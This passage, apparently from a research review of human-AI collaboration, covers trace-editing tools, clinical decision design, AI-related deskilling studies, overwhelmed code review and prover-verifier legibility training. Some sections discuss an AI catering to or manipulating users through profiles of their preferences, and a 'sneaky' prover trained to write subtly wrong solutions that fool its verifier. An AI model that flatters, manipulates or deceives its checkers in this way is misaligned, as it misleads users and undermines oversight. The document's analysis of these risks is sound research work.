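The dilemmas have no right answers, so the study can't show that anyone decided better. According to the abstract, Hippo lets users quickly identify erroneous output, but the researchers did not measure this. The evidence for greater confidence is borderline, in a study that asked nine such questions, and greater confidence would be a drawback if people's decisions had not improved. The sample was too small to detect modest differences, so satisfaction and caution may also have changed.

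Participants' actions are more informative than their ratings. All of them responded when Hippo paused to ask something, but they rarely edited a node unprompted. With the plain text, only four typed any experience or opinion of their own. One participant knew they could edit but not where to start, and another thought the reasoning made too much sense to change. People seem to need a prompt before they add what they know. When prompted, one participant told Hippo that a friend tended to "gaslight", and the answer then included advice on what to do if that happened.

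But the AI has to ask the right person the right question. After the study, a financial analyst used Hippo to think through buying a company and readily answered its questions about that company's market share. When a neuroscientist asked how the brain stores memories, Hippo paused for his input because the trace showed that the model was "a bit fuzzy" on one mechanism. He did not feel like giving any, and the model's uncertainty did not make him the right person to resolve it. One of the study's 16 participants also remarked that too many questions can make an AI look incompetent.

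### Removing and adding steps

Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025), in *Vis-CoT*, tested a similar tool on problems that people could mark as right or wrong. Vis-CoT displays a trace as a graph of steps and gives the user three ways to change it:

- Flagging marks a step as wrong. The step stays on the screen, but the model doesn't see it when it continues.
- Pruning deletes a step and everything that follows from it.
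- Grafting adds a step that the user has written, and the model continues from there.

In one session, the model had to work out how many legs there were on a farm after a farmer sold some cows and bought some chickens. It correctly counted 98, then added two for the farmer and answered 100. The user pruned the step about the farmer and got the right answer in less than 15 seconds.

Pruning an early mistake can also delete correct steps that come after it, because Vis-CoT in its basic form treats each step as depending on the one before. If the model had miscounted the cows in its second step, pruning that step would have deleted a correct count of the chickens too.

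Pather and colleagues compared Vis-CoT with two simpler setups, one that showed only an answer and one that showed a reasoning trace users could read but not change. The 24 participants had backgrounds in computing or related fields, and the model was Llama-2-70B-Chat.

| Problems solved correctly | Answer only | Fixed trace | Vis-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 51.4% | 74.8% | 91.7% |
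| Yes-or-no questions that take several steps | 63.2% | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Planning events and travel | 45.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% |

These are large gains, but the study doesn't show complementarity, because nobody solved the problems without AI. People with a background in computing can do school arithmetic, and grafting lets them write the correct step themselves, so some of the 91.7 per cent may be what they would have scored alone.

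The comparison also put the people with the fixed trace at a disadvantage, because they could only accept the answer or have the model start again. They couldn't reply with a correction such as "don't count the farmer", as they could in an ordinary chatbot. The benefit may therefore come from being able to correct the model at all, and the graph may add little. Neither study compared editing a trace with sending the same correction as an ordinary message, which is the comparison a designer most needs.

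On average, people finished in 285 seconds with Vis-CoT and 411 without it, but they took longer with it when the model's first solution was already right, as it usually is with a better model. Trust rose from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5, but Pather and colleagues don't report whether it was lower when the answer was wrong. They also give no significance tests and don't say how many problems each person attempted. Their reference list credits Lanham and colleagues' study of altered traces to several people who did not write it. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its figures.

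### When an edit changes the answer

Both tools give the model the edited text and let it continue. An edit matters only if the answer depends on that text, and in the experiments with altered traces this dependence varied greatly from task to task.

Adding a fact to the model's reasoning probably affects its answer more reliably than deleting a sentence. If the teacher booking a coach adds that three colleagues are coming, the model has no other source for that number. If she only deletes "Maybe the staff drive separately", the model can make the same assumption again without writing it down, so she would do better to replace the sentence with how the staff will actually travel.

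Hippo highlights the reasoning nodes related to each sentence of an answer so that users can trace the answer back to the reasoning. But it matches nodes to sentences by similarity of meaning, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that these links do not show what caused the answer. A more direct check is to have the model answer several times with the user's edit and several times without it. If the recommendation stays the same, either the edit was irrelevant or the model did not use it.

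Tools like Hippo and Vis-CoT also need access to the model's raw reasoning trace, and both used open-weight models. Users of the leading hosted models have to send their corrections in a message instead.

### A patient who stopped taking a drug

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is too high. His record lists ramipril, a drug that lowers it, but he has told his doctor that he stopped taking it a month ago because it made him cough. An AI that sees only the record will conclude that ramipril isn't enough and recommend adding a second drug, amlodipine. The doctor knows that the reading doesn't measure how well ramipril works, and that the patient may need a different drug instead.

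The AI could present its advice in any of these invented ways:

| Design | What the doctor reads |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | "Blood pressure 162/98 on ramipril. Kidney function normal. One drug is not controlling it. Add amlodipine." |
| Question first | "Is he taking the ramipril as prescribed? Is there anything else that the record leaves out?" |
| Answer with its key assumption | "Add amlodipine. This assumes he takes ramipril every day. If he has stopped, consider replacing it." |

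With the first design, the mistake is in the words "on ramipril", which read like an established fact. The doctor has to notice them and keep in mind what she knows while reading an argument for a different conclusion. The hiring experiment suggests that this is hard even for people who have the information the AI lacks.

The question brings out the fact before a recommendation can sway her, and Hippo's users did answer when asked. But asking takes time with every patient, including those who take their tablets. If one patient in 20 has stopped and a wrong prescription wastes a 20-minute appointment, asking saves an average of one minute per patient, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than a minute. The AI also has to ask at the right times. Rathnayake's *Toward Collaborative AI* (2026) reviewed AI agents in six fields and found that they often struggle to judge when to pause or involve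 a person. Unger and Narayanan argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that researchers neglect the technical problems of collaboration because so much of the field aims to automate human work.

In the third design, the doctor gets one assumption to check and learns what follows if it is false. This works only if the AI's answer depends on the assumption it picks out. Developers can test this by changing the record to say that the patient has stopped ramipril and seeing whether the recommendation changes. But they can't test an assumption nobody thought of, such as that the nurse used the right size of cuff.

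For routine decisions, stating the assumption looks like the best of the three because it takes only a few seconds. Asking first makes more sense when the record often lacks a particular fact or a mistake would be serious. This judgement is based on indirect evidence because the evaluations of Hippo and Vis-CoT did not compare these designs.

Telling the AI something also makes its next answer less independent. If the doctor says she thinks ramipril caused the cough and the AI agrees, she may take its answer as a second opinion when it mostly repeats her own. Kong and colleagues modelled this double counting. She can reduce it by reporting what she knows, that the patient coughed and stopped the tablets, and leaving out her conclusion.

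### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A designer could instead make the doctor record her own decision before she sees the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision and makes people think the case through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such devices in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), and Pang and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the devices reduce over-reliance. Fernandes and colleagues, who found that people overestimated their scores on logic problems, also recommend cognitive forcing functions.

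Yet in the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, everyone decided first, and reading the AI's reasoning still led people to make less use of what only they knew. The two findings are compatible, because that experiment did not test the effect of deciding first. It compared people who saw reasoning with people who didn't, and both had already committed themselves. Invented figures for the share of wrong AI answers that people accept show how both effects could hold:

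| | No reasoning | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer comes first | 40% | 48% |
| Person decides first | 25% | 30% |

Here, deciding first reduces over-reliance and seeing the reasoning increases it, each regardless of the other. Chen and colleagues' participants were all in the bottom row. An experiment with all four groups would show whether this pattern holds.

What people write down before seeing the AI's advice may also matter. Participants in the hiring experiment recorded their decision but not their reason for it. A doctor who has written "change the drug" can talk herself out of it when the AI argues for adding another. If she has written "he stopped taking ramipril a month ago", she can see that the AI's argument conflicts with a fact. The AI in the hiring experiment also never received the personality score, so it couldn't use the score to improve its advice. Deciding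 first may protect a person's judgement, but the AI gets no new information unless the system also passes on what the person wrote.

If the doctor decides first, she does all the work she would have done without the AI. That may be acceptable for a cancer diagnosis, but it would defeat the purpose of an AI that sorts routine letters.

### How much authority the person keeps

A design in which the AI asks first still leaves open who decides once the doctor has answered. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for teams of people and AI agents, uses a five-level scale of human authority. At A1 the agent works alone, at A2 it asks for input at key points, and at A3 the agent and the person go back and forth as equals. At A4 a person leads the work, and at A5 the task depends on continuous human involvement. If the AI asks about ramipril and then writes the prescription itself, it is at about A2.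 If the doctor runs the consultation and the AI advises her, they are at A4.

The tests turn each level into rules about when the agent may contact the person and which decisions the person makes. Researchers can then run the same task at several levels and measure what the person's participation adds.

*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) ranks collaboration on six levels, L0 to L5, by what the AI can do. Systems at L0 and L1 carry out fixed rules. An AI at L4 has memory and learns by itself, and one at L5 also has a personality and social skills. This scale is less useful to a designer because an AI's authority can vary separately from its capability. A hospital may restrict a very capable AI to giving advice. Even a simple thermostat, on the other hand, controls the heating unsupervised. An AI also doesn't need a personality to ask for information it lacks, such as whether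 a patient takes his tablets.

### A formal language for the exchange

*SynLang and Symbiotic Epistemology* (Kapusta, 2025) proposes SynLang, a formal protocol for human-AI symbiosis. Each message names a task, an addressee and a context. The TRACE field lists the kinds of reasoning involved, and the TRACE_FE field explains each one and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. A dissatisfied person can send an instruction to change the reasoning.

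In a medical example, the AI reports that the symptoms fit diabetes (0.89), that the patient's age and weight are risk factors (0.92), and that a blood test rules out a thyroid problem (0.87). A doctor could use these confidence scores to find the weakest point, if they are accurate. Kapusta describes the scores as reasonably calibrated but reports no measurements.

His rule multiplies the confidence of successive steps, which would give about 0.71 here before an adjustment for coherence. Multiplying makes sense when each step depends on the last, but these three findings support the diagnosis separately. Under this rule, every further test result consistent with them would make the doctor less confident.

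The published evidence is a single dialogue, which Kapusta selected from several experiments. A person asks a language model how the philosophy of AI relates to classical philosophy, finds the reply thin, and tells the model not to omit Heidegger and Aristotle. The final answer mentions neither, yet the model reports 0.96 confidence in its summary. Kapusta counts the intervention as a success. He also credits the AI with a kind of self-awareness because of a line in TRACE_FE, though the human had typed that line in the opening message. The dialogue shows that a model can follow a protocol's format without applying a correction made within it.

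SynLang comes with a theorem which says that, for "properly designed" systems,

φ(Cap_H ∪ Cap_A) > max(Cap_H, Cap_A)

where Cap_H and Cap_A are the capabilities of the human and the AI, and φ gives what they can do together. In other words, the pair achieves complementarity. The proof sketch assumes that the human's grasp of context makes up for the AI's failures in unusual cases, that the AI's computing power makes up for human limitations, and that the protocol loses almost no information. If each party makes up for the other's failures and nothing gets lost between them, the pair will of course do better than either. The theorem assumes most of what it concludes, and leaves open whether real pairs behave this way.

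People often don't improve on the AI's answers. Even if a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors and the two communicate perfectly, the pair can do worse than the AI alone if she also rejects too many of its right answers. The theorem does not account for how well she tells right answers from wrong ones, although complementarity depends on it.

### What the AI knows about the person

Tong argues that any effective collaboration requires an AI that can take in and use a person's knowledge, goals and feedback. Both the person and the AI therefore have to develop shared mental models, the overlapping knowledge that lets members of a team coordinate.

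*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) analyses this using situation awareness, which has three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. The doctor and the AI both notice a reading of 162/98, but at the second level the AI sees a treatment that has failed, while the doctor sees a patient without treatment. They therefore disagree at the third level about what a second drug would do. If the AI showed how it interprets the situation, as well as its data and advice, the doctor could more easily find where they disagree.

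The theory comes from human teams and more predictable machines, and *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* warns that the theory's assumptions hold less well for AI agents. A colleague who learns on Monday that a patient has stopped ramipril will normally still know on Friday. An AI may not have recorded this, or may treat the record differently after an update. How much the doctor and the AI need to share depends on how closely their tasks are linked, and if they knew exactly the same things, neither could tell the other anything new.

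An AI may model its user as well as the task. If it records what a clinician is likely to know, it can ask her about the patient's tablets and skip explaining what ramipril does. But if it also records her preferences, it can learn that she dislikes changing prescriptions and give her the advice she wants to hear.

刘 (2026), in *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*, reports on an editorial in *Science* by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL. They argue that AI systems are coming to understand people better than people understand AI. As this continues, the systems' output may increasingly cater to what people expect instead of reflecting reality, and people may become less inclined to doubt it. Horvitz and West want people to examine both what AI does and how it changes their goals and judgements. They warn of a trend but don't establish how often such catering happens.

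Catering to a user becomes manipulation when the AI, or the company behind it, uses information about her to steer her towards something that doesn't serve her. A readable trace doesn't protect her if that information includes which arguments she finds convincing. Developers can test for part of the problem by giving an AI the same patient case with two different profiles of the doctor. The AI should recommend the same treatment both times, though it may reasonably word its answer differently.

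Private knowledge is also often about somebody else. The Hippo participant described a friend who had no say in whether it was shared, and the patient told his doctor about the tablets in confidence. An AI that asks good questions will collect a lot of this information. It should ask only for what the decision requires, and keep facts about a case separate from any lasting profile of the user. The user should be able to read, correct and delete that profile, just as Hippo lets users edit a node.

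## Do people gain or lose skill by working with AI?

Someone may do excellent work with an AI and be unable to do it without one. Researchers therefore separate performance, which is how well a person does with the AI's help, from ability, which is how well she does without it afterwards. Only performance matters for a single task, but a partnership that lasts for years also depends on ability, because a person can improve on an AI's answers only if she has knowledge it lacks or can spot its mistakes. If working with the AI reduces that ability, then even with the same AI, the pair's work will get worse.

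Employers and AI companies can easily observe people's performance but rarely their ability. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock-formation gap. Records of AI use show people drawing on their existing stock of skills, but not whether they are forming new ones. Experiments can measure skill formation, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on that scale.

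### Learning chess from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays far better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether it had ideas that the best human players lacked and could learn. AlphaZero doesn't write a reasoning trace, so they looked for the ideas in its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They worked in four steps:

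1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, and kept positions in which the two preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and some worse sequences that it had considered. They then searched for a pattern in the activations that was stronger along the preferred sequence. Each pattern was a candidate concept.
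3. They tested whether each concept could be taught. An early version of AlphaZero, which seldom found the right moves, trained on positions that illustrated the concept and then tried new ones. The researchers compared it with a copy trained on random positions.
4. They kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games.

In the second step, a pattern is a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation. It has to satisfy

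v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the worse sequence. The dot stands for multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The researchers favoured patterns in which most weights were zero, so that each captured one idea and little else. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

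The third step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, and the fourth removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. Even if people can learn the remaining concepts, they may still be unable to learn most of what AlphaZero computes.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts without being told what they were. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts without help.

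| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first placed the bishop where Black would want to drive it off with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra step helps White because the pawn's advance exposes Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of the four afterwards.

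The study had no control group of grandmasters, although it did compare the AI student with a counterpart trained on random positions. The players may have improved because the first puzzles taught them that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely because these players look for unusual ideas all the time. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because only AlphaZero's move counted as correct. According to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the second test but then chose another.

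The statistics are also weaker than the published paper suggests. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but each change is a whole number of puzzles, so the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, though by a much smaller margin. Schut and colleagues reasonably call the result a proof of concept. The result suggests that experts can learn from a machine's reasoning and apply the lesson without the machine, at least soon afterwards.

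The grandmasters did not need the reasoning in words. They read sequences of moves in a notation they had used for most of their lives, and they had tried to solve each puzzle before they saw AlphaZero's play.

### Learning less with help

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in high school mathematics in which one group of students practised with a GPT-4 tutor with no limits on the help it gave. These students did better during practice but worse when they later worked unaided, according to *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, an analysis of AI in mathematics teaching. Another version of the tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm, though that is a lower standard than teaching students more than ordinary practice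 would.

AI-written hints can meet the higher standard. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive ChatGPT's hints, human tutors' hints, or no help with algebra or statistics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned reliably more than the group without help, but the two groups given hints did not differ reliably from each other.

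In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 professional programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write a complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could, then took a quiz without AI. The researchers checked screen recordings for cheating because 35 per cent of the no-AI participants in an early pilot had used AI anyway.

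The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it, a gap of about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper reports 17. The programmers with AI were not reliably faster on average, but all 26 of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them themselves.

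The programmers used the assistant in very different ways:

| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
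| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, and the 12 in the first three about 33 per cent. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own styles. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more skilled, so the table doesn't show that a programmer who switched styles would learn more.

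Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the overall result conflicts with his employer's commercial interest. The result comes from a single hour with a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need even less from the programmer, to reduce learning further, but they did not test one.

### Losing a skill already acquired

The students and programmers were learning something new, and they may have learned less than they would have without AI, but they did not lose anything they already knew. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI software that points out suspicious growths during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software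 in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the software arrived. Afterwards, when working without it, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

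The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, but the software may not have caused it. Nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to use AI, and the patients examined without it in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find. Seasonal variation or a trend already under way could also have contributed. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI, so this study is best treated as a warning that needs confirming. The benefit of such software is also in doubt. Randomised trials had led doctors to expect higher detection rates, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that later studies of everyday practice have questioned this.

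### Whether the reasoning or the effort protects skill

Access to readable explanations was not enough to protect the skills of programmers working with AI. Of the 25 whose recordings Shen and Tamkin analysed, 21 asked the assistant to explain something at least once, and requests for explanations outnumbered requests for code by 79 to 51. The group still learned less than the programmers without AI, although those who used explanations to check their own understanding seem to have learned a good deal.

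Effort is a better explanation, but it seems to matter only when people do the thinking that the quiz later tests. Programmers who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it in, but did not score noticeably better. The four who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code spent the most time and scored the lowest. The seven who asked only about concepts had to do more of this thinking, because they met many errors and had to work out the causes themselves.

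This remains an inference. The mathematics experiment compared a tutor that withheld answers with one that didn't, and the programming experiment compared having an assistant with not having one. Neither randomly assigned people to read reasoning or to make an effort. The chess study combined effort and reading, because the grandmasters first struggled with each puzzle and then read the machine's solution.

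*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also fits the effort account but doesn't settle whether it is right. Participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse after it was removed. But participants chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more.

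*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice website, from 2018 to 2025. A stronger pattern in practice records that the paper associates with AI use went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper suggests that these contests, which test people without AI, select those who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. This is plausible, but the data are observational, and elite programmers differ from other users in many ways.

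Designers can try to preserve the learner's effort. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI mentoring that was not allowed to give answers and had students reflect on their strategies. It reports that this mentoring can help students manage their own learning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback that makes people think about their own thinking reduces how much work they hand over to an assistant. Handing over less may help people keep their skills, but it is not a measure of skill. A more capable model may make little difference to learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.

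Tong expects explanations to drive a cycle in which people and AI learn from each other, but also lists the gradual loss of human skill among the reasons human-AI teams fail. The same explanation could lead to either outcome. Researchers could study what makes the difference by randomly varying whether learners see the AI's reasoning and whether they must attempt each problem first, then testing everyone without AI a month later.

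Saving effort is a major reason people use AI. If effort protects skill, people have to give up some of that saving to keep their skills. A programmer who works out every error herself loses some of the time the assistant would have saved. She can reasonably do this for the parts of her job she needs to understand and let the AI handle the rest.

### When losing a skill does no harm

People have long given up skills to tools. Someone who can no longer do long division after 20 years of using a calculator has lost very little. Gutoreva and colleagues point out that writing, numeracy and machines all took over some mental work, and that people often reorganised and specialised in response, with no general decline. Licklider would have been glad to forget how to plot graphs, as long as he could still read them. On this view, testing people without AI measures skills they will never need.

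People can rely on calculators for arithmetic because calculators are always at hand, are almost never wrong, and leave the user to decide what to calculate. If the user mistypes a number, a rough estimate is enough to reveal the error. Language models make mistakes that can't be caught this way, and a company can withdraw or alter a hosted model at any time. People who rely on a model may also lose the ability to judge its answers, which Gutoreva and colleagues fear will result from unstructured delegation.

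Anthropic says it ran the programming study because people will need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings, even as AI automates coding. The largest gap in the quiz results was on questions about finding errors, which is one of those skills.

The reviewer described earlier raises accuracy from the AI's 90 per cent to 90.5 by rejecting half of its wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones. If years of relying on the AI reduce the share of wrong answers she catches from 50 to 30 per cent, the pair's accuracy falls to 88.5 per cent, and her employer would get better results from the AI alone. The employer would not notice this decline by measuring only how many answers she processed.

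The objection weakens as AI improves. If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time, the same decline in her skill would let through only two more errors in every 1,000 answers. Few people would keep up a skill to catch two more spelling mistakes, but they might to catch two more wrong drug doses. If colonoscopy software is always running, it may not matter that doctors find fewer adenomas without it, unless it misses some that they would once have caught. To measure that, researchers would have to compare what doctors and software find together soon after the software is introduced and again years later.

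People may not be good judges of when they have reached that point, because someone who can no longer recognize an error won't know she has missed it. People who solved logic problems with a chatbot overestimated their scores. However, the programmers who used AI rated their learning lower than those who didn't, and some said they had been lazy or had gaps in their understanding.

### Results that would show mutualism or parasitism

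To classify a partnership, researchers would have to follow people for years and measure both their work with the AI and their ability without it. They would also have to compare them with similar people who did the same work without AI, because a beginner who learns something with an AI might have learned more without it, and an expert's skills can fade for unrelated reasons. The table assumes that the AI's side gains something, even if only revenue for its developer.

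| Work with the AI | Ability without the AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Better | As good or better | Mutualism |
| Better | Worse | Depends on whether the person will need the lost skill |
| No better | Worse | Parasitism |

The chess study comes closest to the first row, but it measured the grandmasters only before and after a short course of study. On average, the programmers with AI had a result like the third row, since they learned less and were not reliably faster. One hour is too short to establish a parasitic relationship, though, and the same people might have gained speed on later tasks.

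Many long-term users will probably end up in the middle row, with better work and weaker skills. A translator who drafts faster with AI but slowly forgets vocabulary is still better off if she notices when a sentence means the wrong thing. If she stops noticing, the quality of her work depends entirely on the AI, and the service she pays for has made her easier to replace. Researchers could detect the change by occasionally planting errors in the AI's drafts and recording how many she finds.

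## What happens when the AI's work is too long or too hard to follow?

### More work than people can review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output in pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for review before adding them to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The first row of the table covers the 564 who were active for at least three months.

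| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. In the later period, there were 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. The reviewers did more than before and commented on more pull requests in total, but most of their extra work went into approvals without comment.

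The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that the measure misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews that no longer happen may never have caught much. Review also teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works, and the share of undone changes doesn't measure whether they still learn this.

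This company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so increases may be smaller at other companies. Thin review also occurs elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review.

AI companies have even more to review. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions from that month. A person spending one second on each, without breaks, would need over 31 years.

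### Having time to read and being able to judge

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Work that is too long needs a different remedy from work that is too hard. A programmer could check 2,000 lines of ordinary code if she had a free day or a colleague to share the work. But a biologist might spend a month on half a page of advanced algebra and still not know whether it was right.

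Sampling helps when an AI produces too much work to check in full. Suppose an AI answers 10,000 routine questions and a reviewer checks 200 of them at random. If she finds four mistakes, the overall error rate is probably between about 1 and 5 per cent. This gives her a basis for deciding how much to trust the AI. The sample will probably miss the most damaging mistake, so she should still check the riskiest answers individually.

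But sampling works only if she can tell whether the sampled answers are right. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment had only eight answers to judge, yet reading the model's reasoning didn't help them reject the wrong ones. A shorter trace would have saved them time, but they would still have lacked the physics knowledge to judge the answers.

### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

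Developers could try training a model to write difficult work in a way that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems. A model rewarded only for correct answers became accurate, but people working under time pressure found its solutions hard to evaluate.

They then set up a game between two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, judges them. Each round has three steps:

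1. The researchers train the verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier provers. It learns to give each solution a score between 0 and 1 according to how likely it is to be correct.
2. They train the prover, assigning it at random to be helpful or sneaky on each problem. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
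3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start the next round.

In an invented example, the prover has to work out how many books remain after a shop with 17 boxes of 24 sells 39. In an early sneaky solution, it might give 17 × 24 as 500, an error the verifier soon learns to reject. In a later one, it might correctly calculate 408 but then give 408 − 39 as 379 instead of 369, which the verifier can catch only by checking the subtraction. Training also encourages the helpful prover to set out each step so that a weaker model can confirm it.

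Ideally, the result is complete and sound. It is complete if the helpful prover always writes a correct solution and the verifier always accepts it. It is sound if the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Real models achieve neither perfectly, so the researchers looked for improvement from round to round.

Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. They also asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. As the models' training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The researchers were surprised that what made a solution easier for a small model to check also seemed to make it easier for people to check.

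People may simply have become more willing to accept any solution, which would also explain the human results. It would raise their scores on helpful solutions, most of which are right, and lower their scores on sneaky ones, which are meant to be wrong. The sneaky solutions were also getting subtler, which would lower people's scores even if their judgement hadn't changed. A more direct test would check whether people catch more of the helpful prover's unintentional mistakes, since those are the ones its users would see.

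The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Whether legibility makes up for this loss depends on how many errors the reader can correct. As an invented example, suppose the less legible model is right 95 per cent of the time and nobody can check it, while the legible one is right 90 per cent of the time. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the legible model's right answers has to correct more than 68 per cent of its wrong ones before the pair is more accurate than the less legible model. Below that rate, the more readable model leaves its user worse off.

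A later study suggests that the conflict between legibility and performance extends beyond this game. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Kambhampati's group trained models on different kinds of reasoning text and asked people to rate each kind. DeepSeek R1's raw traces improved the models' accuracy the most, but people found them the least comprehensible and the most tiring to read. Correct traces generated by an algorithm received the best ratings and improved accuracy the least. Summaries and post-hoc explanations of R1's traces were easier to read than the traces but less useful for training.

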